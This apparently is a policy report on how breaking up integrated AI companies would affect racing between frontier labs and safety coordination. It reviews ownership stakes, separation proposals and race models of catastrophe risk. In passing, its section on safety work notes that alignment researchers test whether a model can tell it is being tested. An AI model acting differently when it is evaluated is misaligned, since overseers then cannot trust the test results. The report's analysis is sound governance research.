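# Breaking Up Integrated AI Companies: Effects on Racing and Safety Coordination

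## What a breakup would separate, and the two safety worries

Modern AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants are built through a supply chain with four main stages: chips, cloud computing, model development and products. A few technology companies each own businesses at several of these stages. Research institutes, antitrust writers and former regulators have proposed splitting up these companies, mostly to promote competition. A split could also affect the safety of the most capable AI models, because it could change who builds them, who pays for the work and who can supervise it. People disagree about whether these changes would improve safety.

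The chain begins with firms that design specialised chips. Data-centre operators fill buildings with these chips and rent out the computing power, a business called cloud computing. The chips, data centres and electricity together are called compute. A model developer buys or rents compute to train a model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. A frontier developer, or lab, trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. The chain ends with the products through which people use a model, such as a chat app, a search engine or an office suite.

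*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Google as its example of a fully integrated company, one that owns a business at every stage of the AI supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them. It rents out compute through Google Cloud, draws on data from Search, and reaches the public through Android and the Play store. Corrigan concludes that this integration keeps Google's costs low and leaves other firms with little leverage over it. He contrasts Google with Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and sells an app, but relies on other companies that own most of what it needs to do either.

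### Who owns what in late 2026

In this report, an integrated company is one that develops frontier models and also owns a chip, cloud computing or large product business. An independent developer is a lab not owned by a chip, cloud or consumer technology company. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main independents, but cloud companies hold large shares in both.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Neither company's shares carry votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a company of their own. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. Alongside the listing, Google, Microsoft and several chip companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares, including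 $10 billion by Nvidia (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI is still private. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025 to 24% by September 2026, and Microsoft did not explain the dilution, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon has paid $50 billion for roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

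The labels "integrated" and "independent" are imprecise. OpenAI is independent by ownership, but it is spending money on its own chip, Jalapeno, and on a consumer device, according to a report from The Information relayed by the German investor page *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's lab xAI in 2026, rents data-centre capacity to xAI's competitor Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, a figure that capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes from SpaceX's prospectus.

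| Company | Chips | Cloud and data centres | Models | Main products | Shareholdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own designs (TPU), plus Nvidia's for cloud customers | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Play store | 13.4% of Anthropic, without votes |
| Microsoft | Own designs (Maia, Cobalt), plus bought chips | Azure | In-house models beside OpenAI's and others' | Windows, Microsoft 365, LinkedIn, Xbox | 24% of OpenAI; some of Anthropic |
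| Amazon | Own designs (Trainium), plus bought chips | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nova | Online shop, Prime | 14.6% of Anthropic, without votes; about 5% of OpenAI |
| Meta | Own designs (MTIA), plus bought chips | Own data centres; also an AWS customer | Own models | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | No known stake in the other labs here |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Mostly bought from Nvidia | Own data centres, partly let to Anthropic | Grok | X, Starlink | No known stake in the other labs here |
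| OpenAI | Mostly rented; own chip under way | Rents from Microsoft, Amazon and others | GPT-6 series | ChatGPT; a device planned | Owners include its nonprofit parent, Microsoft and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Rents Google's, Amazon's and others' | Rents | Claude | Claude app and coding tools | Owners include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia |

Microsoft and Amazon each own part of both independents and sell the independents' models alongside their own. Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on its Bedrock service in its third-quarter results. According to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus, Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the big clouds' marketplaces in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026.

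### What structural separation would forbid

Structural separation is a rule or order that bars one company from owning two specified lines of business. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, wants American policymakers to use it on AI. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* has four main versions, which would land on quite different companies:

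- *Bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other software runs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each have to choose between renting out compute and training models.
- *Make the big technology companies divest their cloud businesses.* Azure, AWS and Google Cloud would become separate firms. Gemini could stay with Search and Android, so Google would remain an integrated company by the definition above.
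- *Bar model companies from other AI markets.* This one reaches the independents too. On a strict reading OpenAI could license its models to other firms but could not run ChatGPT.
- *Bar chip designers from investing in AI developers.* Nvidia's Anthropic shares are the obvious target, though Google and Amazon design chips as well, and a literal rule would catch their stakes.

AI Now also raises the possibility of banning large technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres. That would go much further, because Google would then have to rent compute, much as Anthropic does.

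All of these are forms of vertical separation, which splits a company between stages of the supply chain. AI Now's list does not include horizontal breakups, which would split one business into several that compete in the same market, such as one lab into two. It also does not directly address the cloud companies' minority shareholdings. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, proposes making the companies unwind their crossholdings, arguing that these bind the most promising labs to the firms they might otherwise displace. Selling the shares would not by itself end the dependence. Sharma notes, for example, that Microsoft may use OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032.

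A well-known precedent for a line-of-business ban is the 1956 antitrust settlement that barred AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, from every industry outside telecommunications and made it license its patents free of charge. Corrigan, who discusses the case, also points out that a breakup moves parts of a company's capacity to build AI into other firms rather than abolishing it.

### What safety work consists of, and why it is expensive

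A frontier developer has much the same safety work to do whoever owns it. Evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that detects misuse after release. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, including when it can tell it is being tested. Security teams protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Many labs publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities trigger which of these protections.

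Safety work uses the same people and machines as the next model. Evaluators need the finished model or something close to it, since later training can add abilities that an early test would miss. Their work therefore falls in the weeks when the company could be selling the model. They also have to give the model good tools and many attempts, because failure on a poorly equipped attempt is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Tasks that take a model hours tie up chips for that whole time. Filters use compute on every query for as long as the product is on sale, and they turn away some harmless requests, which irritates customers. When a test finds a problem, the developer has to fix it and test again.

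A delay also costs developers that rent their compute. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Lichtenberg reports that it owes the money "regardless of actual usage". Researchers can use the chips during a delay, but the rent stays due on schedule while the revenue meant to cover it arrives later.

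### The racing worry

A developer is racing when it develops or releases AI faster than it would choose to if its rivals were bound to the same pace. The worry is that a breakup would leave more independent developers at the frontier, who would race harder, test less and have more trouble coordinating.

A lab that holds a model back for a month of extra testing loses a month of sales and perhaps its lead, while the benefit, a smaller chance of a serious accident, goes mostly to people outside the company. A lab with one comparable rival may expect to keep most of its customers through the delay. If it has five, one of them is nearly always about to release a model, and the safety team has to argue for delay again each time. Pacing, which is deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, also becomes harder with more labs. A lab will slow down only if it believes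 the others will, and each additional lab adds another promise that somebody has to obtain and check.

Having more developers also creates more chances for a dangerous release. If each developer independently has a one-in-ten chance in a given year of releasing something dangerous that it should have caught, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 47% with six. This calculation holds each developer's carelessness fixed, but the racing worry is that carelessness would grow with more rivals.

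The people who hold this view are mainly AI governance researchers who think of AI development as a race, along with some lab leaders. OpenAI put a version of it in its 2018 charter, which promised that the company would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. That argument was about rivalry in general. It counts against breakups only if a split would put more developers at the frontier, which is not obvious.

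Corrigan wants more competition in AI, but the example of AT&T also supports the other side. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, could do long-range science partly because the telephone monopoly spared it from having to show quick commercial results. AT&T also kept inventions off the market, including the answering machine and the speakerphone, because it feared they would hurt its business. Corrigan treats this as a failing, but a company under little pressure to release products would appeal to someone who wants a dangerous model held back until testing is done. The analogy is limited, though, because AT&T was protecting its revenue, and the case gives no reason to think it would have withheld a profitable product on safety grounds.

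The large companies object that breakups would slow American AI development, whereas the racing worry is that breakups would speed AI development up. Corrigan writes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have lobbied for the view that only big firms have the resources to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China.

### The concentration worry

On the opposing view the integrated companies are themselves the hazard, and a government cannot properly oversee them while they stay whole.

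If a few developers build nearly identical systems, those systems have the same vulnerabilities and blind spots, a condition Corrigan calls a "digital monoculture". In July 2024, for example, a fault at one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled computers across airports, hospitals and government agencies. An integrated company can put one model into a search engine, an office suite and a phone system, so a flaw in the model would reach all three.

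Another part is about power over other developers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own compute needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and may learn things about its operations that help their own products. The warning is about business risk, but it also applies to safety, because a cautious lab that gets its chips and nearly half its sales through rivals can go only as slowly as those rivals' terms allow.

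Integration may also weaken oversight. A government that runs on a company's cloud and software is less able to threaten that company, and Corrigan reports that American defence officials have already found that concentration among their suppliers weakens their negotiating position. Corrigan also notes that social media companies, several of them now in AI, played down risks to their users' mental health. Sharma adds that the crossholdings would let one firm's failure spread to the rest. If so, regulators might hesitate to take tough action against any of them. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, says the stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

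Apart from Khan, the main sources here that raise this worry are AI Now, Corrigan and Sharma. They argue mostly from competition, national security and financial stability, and very little from dangerous model capabilities. Some of the safety argument above therefore extends what they wrote, just as the racing worry has to be extended before it applies to breakups.

The two worries conflict most directly over the crossholdings. Sharma objects to them because they dampen the incentive to compete. If that is correct, Amazon, which has money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, has some reason to prefer that neither drive the other out of business, and anyone who fears racing might want to keep the crossholdings. But they cannot restrain racing much. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no vote, and Sharma's own article describes the two labs as being in a trillion-dollar race to the stock market.

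## How vertical separation and horizontal breakup change the number of developers

The worry about racing depends on how many frontier developers a breakup leaves, and most of the proposals would not immediately add any. If a court separates a company's cloud business from its lab, there is still one lab. The number changes later, as labs close, former owners start new ones, and newcomers arrive.

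Any breakup would start from a small number of leading AI developers. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI" at the leading edge. They place Meta among the companies that follow about six months behind.

A breakup also changes how much compute and money each developer has, how easily newcomers can enter, and the prize for being first, which is the extra profit a developer can expect from having the best model before its rivals do. A bigger prize generally gives developers a stronger reason to hurry, though the relationship is less simple in models of races.

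### A lab spun off from its parent

Suppose a court made DeepMind a separate company. DeepMind would take its staff and the Gemini models, and Google would keep Search, Android, its chips and its data centres. The number of frontier developers would stay the same unless Google hired a new team and started again, which would add one. A rich company can build a new frontier developer quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that xAI reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which they take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

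Separation from Google would change DeepMind's finances more than the number of developers. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, an earlier version of the same paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out that big technology companies can use their own compute at below-market prices. An independent DeepMind would pay the market price. It would also lose the backing of Google's advertising profits and its guaranteed place in Google's products.

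Whether a spun-off lab could afford to stay at the frontier depends on how fast costs grow. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems has roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose a lab must spend $10 billion on training this year and has $8 billion left from sales after paying to run its models. If training costs triple each year and the money left from sales doubles, the shortfall is $2 billion in the first year, $14 billion in the second and $58 billion in the third. Only the tripling comes from the estimate; the other figures are invented. A parent with a large advertising business might cover that shortfall. An independent lab has to persuade outside investors to cover it every year, and if it fails once, it stops training frontier models. The breakup would then have reduced the number of frontier developers by one, leaving the market more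 concentrated than before.

Several smaller labs have already left in roughly this way. In 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the market was an important factor in all three deals. Character.ai later stopped developing its own models and switched to ones that anyone can download, but it still went bankrupt, as Pennarun recounts in *AI is getting cheaper. It’s also risking becoming a walled garden*. It was spending about $10 million a month on compute in 2025, which is tiny by frontier standards. Its trouble was the cost of answering users who paid little or nothing. We can therefore learn little about DeepMind from this case, except that millions of devoted users don't guarantee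 that a lab can pay its bills.

DeepMind would start from a much stronger position. OpenAI raised $110 billion in a single funding round in February 2026, which suggests that a leading lab can fund itself without a parent company. But Amazon and Nvidia were among the investors, and some separation proposals would bar chip and cloud companies from investing in labs. A lab spun off while investors are eager would probably survive, but one spun off just before a crash might be bought by another large company. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

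Entry would become somewhat easier, because Google's cloud business would no longer have its own lab to favour when chips are scarce. The effect on the reward for leading is harder to predict. A better Gemini would no longer bring DeepMind extra Search and Android revenue, so a lead would be worth less. But an independent DeepMind might win customers that now avoid buying from Google because it competes with them.

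### Cloud companies barred from owning labs

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, has proposed separating companies that own AI infrastructure from companies that own AI systems, modeled on the rule that split commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. When asked whether Amazon would have to divest either its cloud or its AI systems, she said it would (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

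Amazon would presumably keep its cloud, which is far larger than its Nova model business, and Microsoft would probably do the same. Each would then sell or close its own model team. Neither team is on Goldstein and Salib's list, so closing both would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, but it would remove two well-funded developers that might have reached the frontier later. Google is a harder case because it could either keep its cloud and sell DeepMind, as in the spin-off discussed above, or keep DeepMind and sell the cloud. None of these companies' choices would create a new lab.

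Vertical separation could make entry easier for some developers and harder for others. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models, and they warned that it could use this leverage to "strangle" OpenAI. A cloud company without a lab has no such motive, so a newcomer could expect fairer treatment. But separation also keeps out the companies best able to pay for a new frontier lab. If it covered minority shareholdings, it could cut off funding for existing independent labs too. Vipra and Korinek float a rule that would bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in compute or search. Amazon and Google would then have to give up their Anthropic shares or a large part of their own business.

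Vertical separation would probably reduce the profit from having the best model. A cloud company with the best model earns money on both the model and the compute that customers rent to run it. A separate lab earns money only on the model, and its costs include the cloud company's profit margin. Korinek and Vipra list avoiding these stacked margins as a benefit of integration.

### A model company barred from selling applications

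Under this rule OpenAI would have to hand ChatGPT to a separate company, which could then buy models from OpenAI or anyone else. The number of developers would stay the same at first, but OpenAI's income would change because subscribers would pay ChatGPT's new owner and OpenAI would receive a wholesale price. Goldstein and Salib report that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and that OpenAI expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

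OpenAI would also lose direct access to its users' conversations, but this may matter less than it seems. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is nearly irrelevant to this process.

A rule against combining a model with an app would help newcomers more than any other vertical rule. Vipra and Korinek explain that vertical integration raises the cost of entry because a new firm has to invest at several stages to match the incumbents' costs. Under this rule, a new lab would need a good model but not a consumer brand. It would also face less customer inertia, because people tend to stay with the chatbot they know, while a company that buys models in bulk has a strong reason to compare them each month.

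Because apps could switch models so easily, the lab with the best model could win most of the big apps within weeks and lose them just as fast when a rival released something better. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was already close to Bertrand competition in 2024, meaning that sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving each customer. At such prices, no lab recovers the cost of training. More labs would therefore try to compete under the rule, but fewer of them could pay for the next model, so the number of developers could end up higher or lower than today's.

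### One lab split into two

Suppose instead that a court divided OpenAI into two labs, each with half the staff and half the compute. Both could start with the same model, since copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. The number of frontier developers would immediately rise by one.

If a horizontal breakup left each successor with half the compute, each would lose much less than half its performance. A model's capability grows as a power of the compute used to train it, and Goldstein and Salib write that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. Even if that means only a hundredfold increase, performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, so a lab with half the compute gets about 90% of the performance. "Performance" is a loose measure here, but it is clear enough that both halves would stay near the frontier for a while.

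Training the next model is the harder problem. Each half would need a full training budget, with only half the customers to pay for it. Vipra and Korinek observe that, on production costs alone, a single producer would be most efficient, because labs training similar models duplicate one another's spending. Researchers also prefer employers with a lot of compute and strong colleagues, so whichever half pulled ahead could more easily hire from the other. Investors might end up backing only one of them.

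Until then, the two halves would have strong reasons to hurry. Their products would begin as near-copies, so customers could switch easily, and whichever half released a better model first could take much of the other's business. Other companies would be hardly more or less likely to enter the market, though they might find it easier to poach some staff.

The worry about racing best fits horizontal breakup, which the reformers discussed here are not asking for. AI Now and Jayapal want separation between stages. Vipra and Korinek would accept breakups as a last resort, and they also mean dividing companies by function.

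### How many developers the market can support

Any of these changes in the number of developers might not last. If customers' spending can sustain only four frontier labs, a fifth lab created by a court will eventually fail, be sold or push out one of the others. The long-run number depends on costs and demand, and researchers disagree about how many labs those will support.

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two can. Railways are the classic example, because a second line along the same route costs nearly as much as the first and adds little. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable AI models tend toward natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal (over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), but answering one more question costs very little. One model can also serve many industries, and newcomers have to compete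 for scarce chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less advanced models, and said that a large enough market might support more than one firm at the top.

A year later, Korinek and Vipra described a more competitive market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two answers and pick the better one. The top lab's answer would beat the fourth lab's only 57.7% of the time. Korinek and Vipra still argued that a market of a given size supports fewer firms as the cost of developing a frontier model rises, but they could not tell whether that cost or the market would grow faster.

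A rough calculation shows why the growth rates of costs and income matter. Suppose AI labs together earn $120 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The industry can then support six labs. If the cost per lab triples each year while combined income doubles, it can support four labs after one year and two or three after two. If income quadruples instead, it can support eight after one year. This calculation is crude because it ignores price cuts and differences between products. In this model, a breakup affects the number of labs only by changing costs or income.

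Goldstein and Salib think the market can hold several firms. They argue that training costs should be judged relative to demand, and give the example of a developer that spends perhaps $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving users to earn more than $10 billion. They also stress fast-following, which means building a model nearly as good as the best one, slightly later and much more cheaply. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, which clearly outperformed GPT-4. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for both Claude and ChatGPT.

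Goldstein and Salib's cost example leaves out research spending. They acknowledge that frontier companies lose money overall, which they attribute to heavy spending on research and growth. But they also say that a lab that stops advancing has free competitors at its level within about six months. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore pay for research as well as the training run, so research belongs among the fixed costs. The sums have also grown. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon total at least $231 billion over roughly a decade, though that pays for serving customers as well as for training.

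The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both see many developers behind the frontier and only a few at it. A spun-off lab that ran out of money would therefore probably fall behind the frontier and keep releasing cheaper models, which would reduce the number of frontier labs but leave the total number of developers unchanged.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should leave the market's structure alone for now, because it has enough competition to push companies forward and enough profit to reward the winners. They judge the market by the speed of innovation. They say they are very sympathetic to the argument for slowing AI down on safety grounds, but treat it as a separate question. Someone who fears racing could therefore accept their whole description of the market and wish the market were different.

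Public rankings may also make the leading labs look closer than they are. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are now too risky to release. Korinek and Vipra describe a loop in which a lab with better internal models builds its next model faster and pulls further ahead. If the loop is strong, the number of companies at the frontier could shrink towards one even though released models look evenly matched, and a breakup that only changed who owns the labs would not prevent it.

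### Which stage could stop a lab?

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that slowing AI is easiest when each stage of the supply chain has only one company and no company owns several stages. Its example has five companies: one makes the chips, one maintains the operating systems, one collects the training data, one trains the base models and one fine-tunes them for use. If any of the five becomes alarmed, it can make progress harder for the rest, because they can't turn to a competitor. A fully integrated monopolist would also end the race, but slowing AI would then depend on that one company's caution.

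Adding rival labs increases risk because one careless lab is enough to cause harm. Vertical separation may have the opposite effect, since a single careful company in the supply chain may be enough to slow a dangerous project. If each of five companies in the chain had an independent 30% chance of objecting to such a project, the chance that at least one would object would be 83%, compared with 30% for a single integrated company.

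AI Impacts concedes that none of the five could completely stop development. Vipra and Korinek also give a reason for caution, since a few large companies earning monopoly profits could buy up chips and talent and advance faster than many poorer ones. Although a single company at the model stage would have no rival to beat, it would have more money to spend on moving quickly.

The real supply chain is also quite different from the example. Frontier labs do their own fine-tuning and build many of their own practice problems for reinforcement learning. Their servers mostly run on free operating systems that no company can withdraw. Chip and cloud companies are therefore the only outside suppliers with leverage over the labs.

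Nvidia is only partly the kind of bottleneck AI Impacts has in mind. It had about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, by an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite, but Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic rents chips from Google and Amazon. If Nvidia stopped selling, OpenAI and xAI would be hurt more than Google and Anthropic, though only gradually, because they would keep the chips already installed. Companies have less choice further up the supply chain. Google and Nvidia design chips but rely on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced machines. A refusal by TSMC or ASML to supply them would affect nearly every lab, including Google's, but the effects would take months or years to be felt, and makers of phones and cars would also be hurt.

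A cloud company could cut off an AI lab within a day by switching off the servers the lab rents. Microsoft could have done that to OpenAI while their exclusive contract lasted. Today OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several providers, so one provider's refusal would reduce a lab's capacity and delay its next model. Stopping the lab altogether would require several providers to act together and turn away some of their biggest customers. Google, Meta and SpaceX train in their own data centres, so no outside cloud company could cut them off.

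A lab can also choose to delay its own training, as Anthropic recently did when it postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the American government to have the power to block training runs and releases, but Axios found that eleven weeks after his first call for oversight, no new law had followed.

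Separating Google's cloud and data centres from DeepMind would therefore add an outside check where there is none now, because DeepMind would have to rent its compute from a company that could refuse. The check would be weak as long as DeepMind could rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead. It would become strong only if the cloud market were much more concentrated, which antitrust authorities try to prevent, or if all sellers of compute enforced the same safety terms.

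## What race models say about the number of competitors

A breakup could leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, add one, or remove one that runs out of money. The effect on safety depends on how labs respond to an extra rival. Because there are no past AI races to learn from, economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of how such races might go. In most models, more rivals mean more danger, but the reasons differ, and in some the effect shrinks or reverses.

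### Skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because the losers never finish.

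A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The simplest case assumes that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). At this Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

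If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 67% with three teams and 75% with four. Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams in this formula. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and four teams run a 50% risk.

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about skill, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When each team knows its own skill, or when everyone knows everyone's, the same values of µ and e give risks of 67%, 75% and 80% for two, three and four teams. However, if teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

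The case where all teams know one another's skill is probably closest to the present market, since labs can test one another's released models. In this case, the only skill difference that affects the leader's choice of safety level is the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The runner-up can win by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That is worth doing unless the leader's safety is at or below Δ/e, where e is enmity, so the leader chooses Δ/e. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk is 40%.

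So it matters which lab a court splits. If it divides the leader into two equally skilled halves, the gap between the top two falls to zero, and the winner takes no precautions. If it splits a lab further back, the leader's margin stays the same, or widens if the halves come out weaker. A spin-off that weakened the leading lab without adding a new one would also narrow the gap. The formula is too stark to take literally, but it suggests that counting labs isn't enough to predict how a breakup would affect safety.

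Armstrong and colleagues briefly considered mergers and breakups, and thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. They thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams forgot what they knew of each other's capabilities. If OpenAI were split in two, the halves would know each other's capabilities better than any two labs do now.

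Enmity also matters for the crossholdings that some reformers want to unwind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to donate part of the prize if it wins. Losing is then less bad, so the teams behave as if they had less enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the other teams consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by more than a third.

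Shares in a rival should work in a similar way. If Google cared only about money and the prize were the same size whoever won, its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity towards Anthropic from 1 to about 0.87. If Anthropic led and Google came second, Anthropic's safety level would then be about 15% higher than without the stake. The stake would not lower Anthropic's enmity towards Google, because Anthropic owns none of Google. On this reasoning, a rule that made Google sell its stake would remove a small restraint on racing.

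### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams don't have to use resources to gain skill. In a real lab, the chips and engineers used to make an AI system stronger could be used to test it instead. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) build their model around this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe.

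In one race model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the probability of catastrophe once it arrives is higher. This is the closest match in the literature to a court splitting one lab in two.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources make them safer. Above it, extra resources increase the risk, and firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

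The critical size matters for vertical separation, which could leave DeepMind without Google's advertising profits. If the market is below the critical size, a poorer DeepMind would spend less on safety and its AGI would be more dangerous, though it would arrive later. If the market is above it, taking money away would reduce the risk. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's summary gives a number for the critical size, so it is unclear whether today's market, with about four frontier labs, is above or below it. The authors favour limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is roughly the opposite of a breakup.

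### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the effect of adding a lab to the race. In its model, the race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its compute for safety and divides the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers. It chooses its research share once and cannot change it later. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to earn.

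Slowing down has two effects on danger. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, which lowers the hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. But the world also spends more months exposed to the models it already has. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. Racing labs settle at the research share where

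V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The symbols on the right are:

- N, the number of labs.
- r, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers money now to money a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
- κ (kappa), how strongly a head start helps a lab win the market. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.
- π (pi), the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs could earn. If the prize is worth Π and each lab also has a business worth B whether or not it wins, π equals Π/(Π + NB).

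The condition follows from one lab's choice of speed. If the lab finishes a month sooner, it gains r because its money arrives earlier, and κ(N−1)π/N because its odds of winning the prize improve. It also adds to the hazard, but it counts only its own share of the loss, V/N, since the other labs would bear the rest. The lab keeps speeding up until V/N equals the total gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

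Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, no lab can gain on another, and the labs together take the whole hazard into account. They would accept an extra month of delay whenever V is at least r. Racing labs would need a much higher V, and this threshold, which Gan calls the hurdle, rises with the number of labs. The table uses his assumption that the prize is worth three times each lab's other business.

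| Labs | Nr | κ(N−1)π | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 0.5% | 7.5% × 1 × 0.60 = 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.75% | 7.5% × 2 × 0.50 = 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 1.0% | 7.5% × 3 × 0.43 = 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
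| Three, common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

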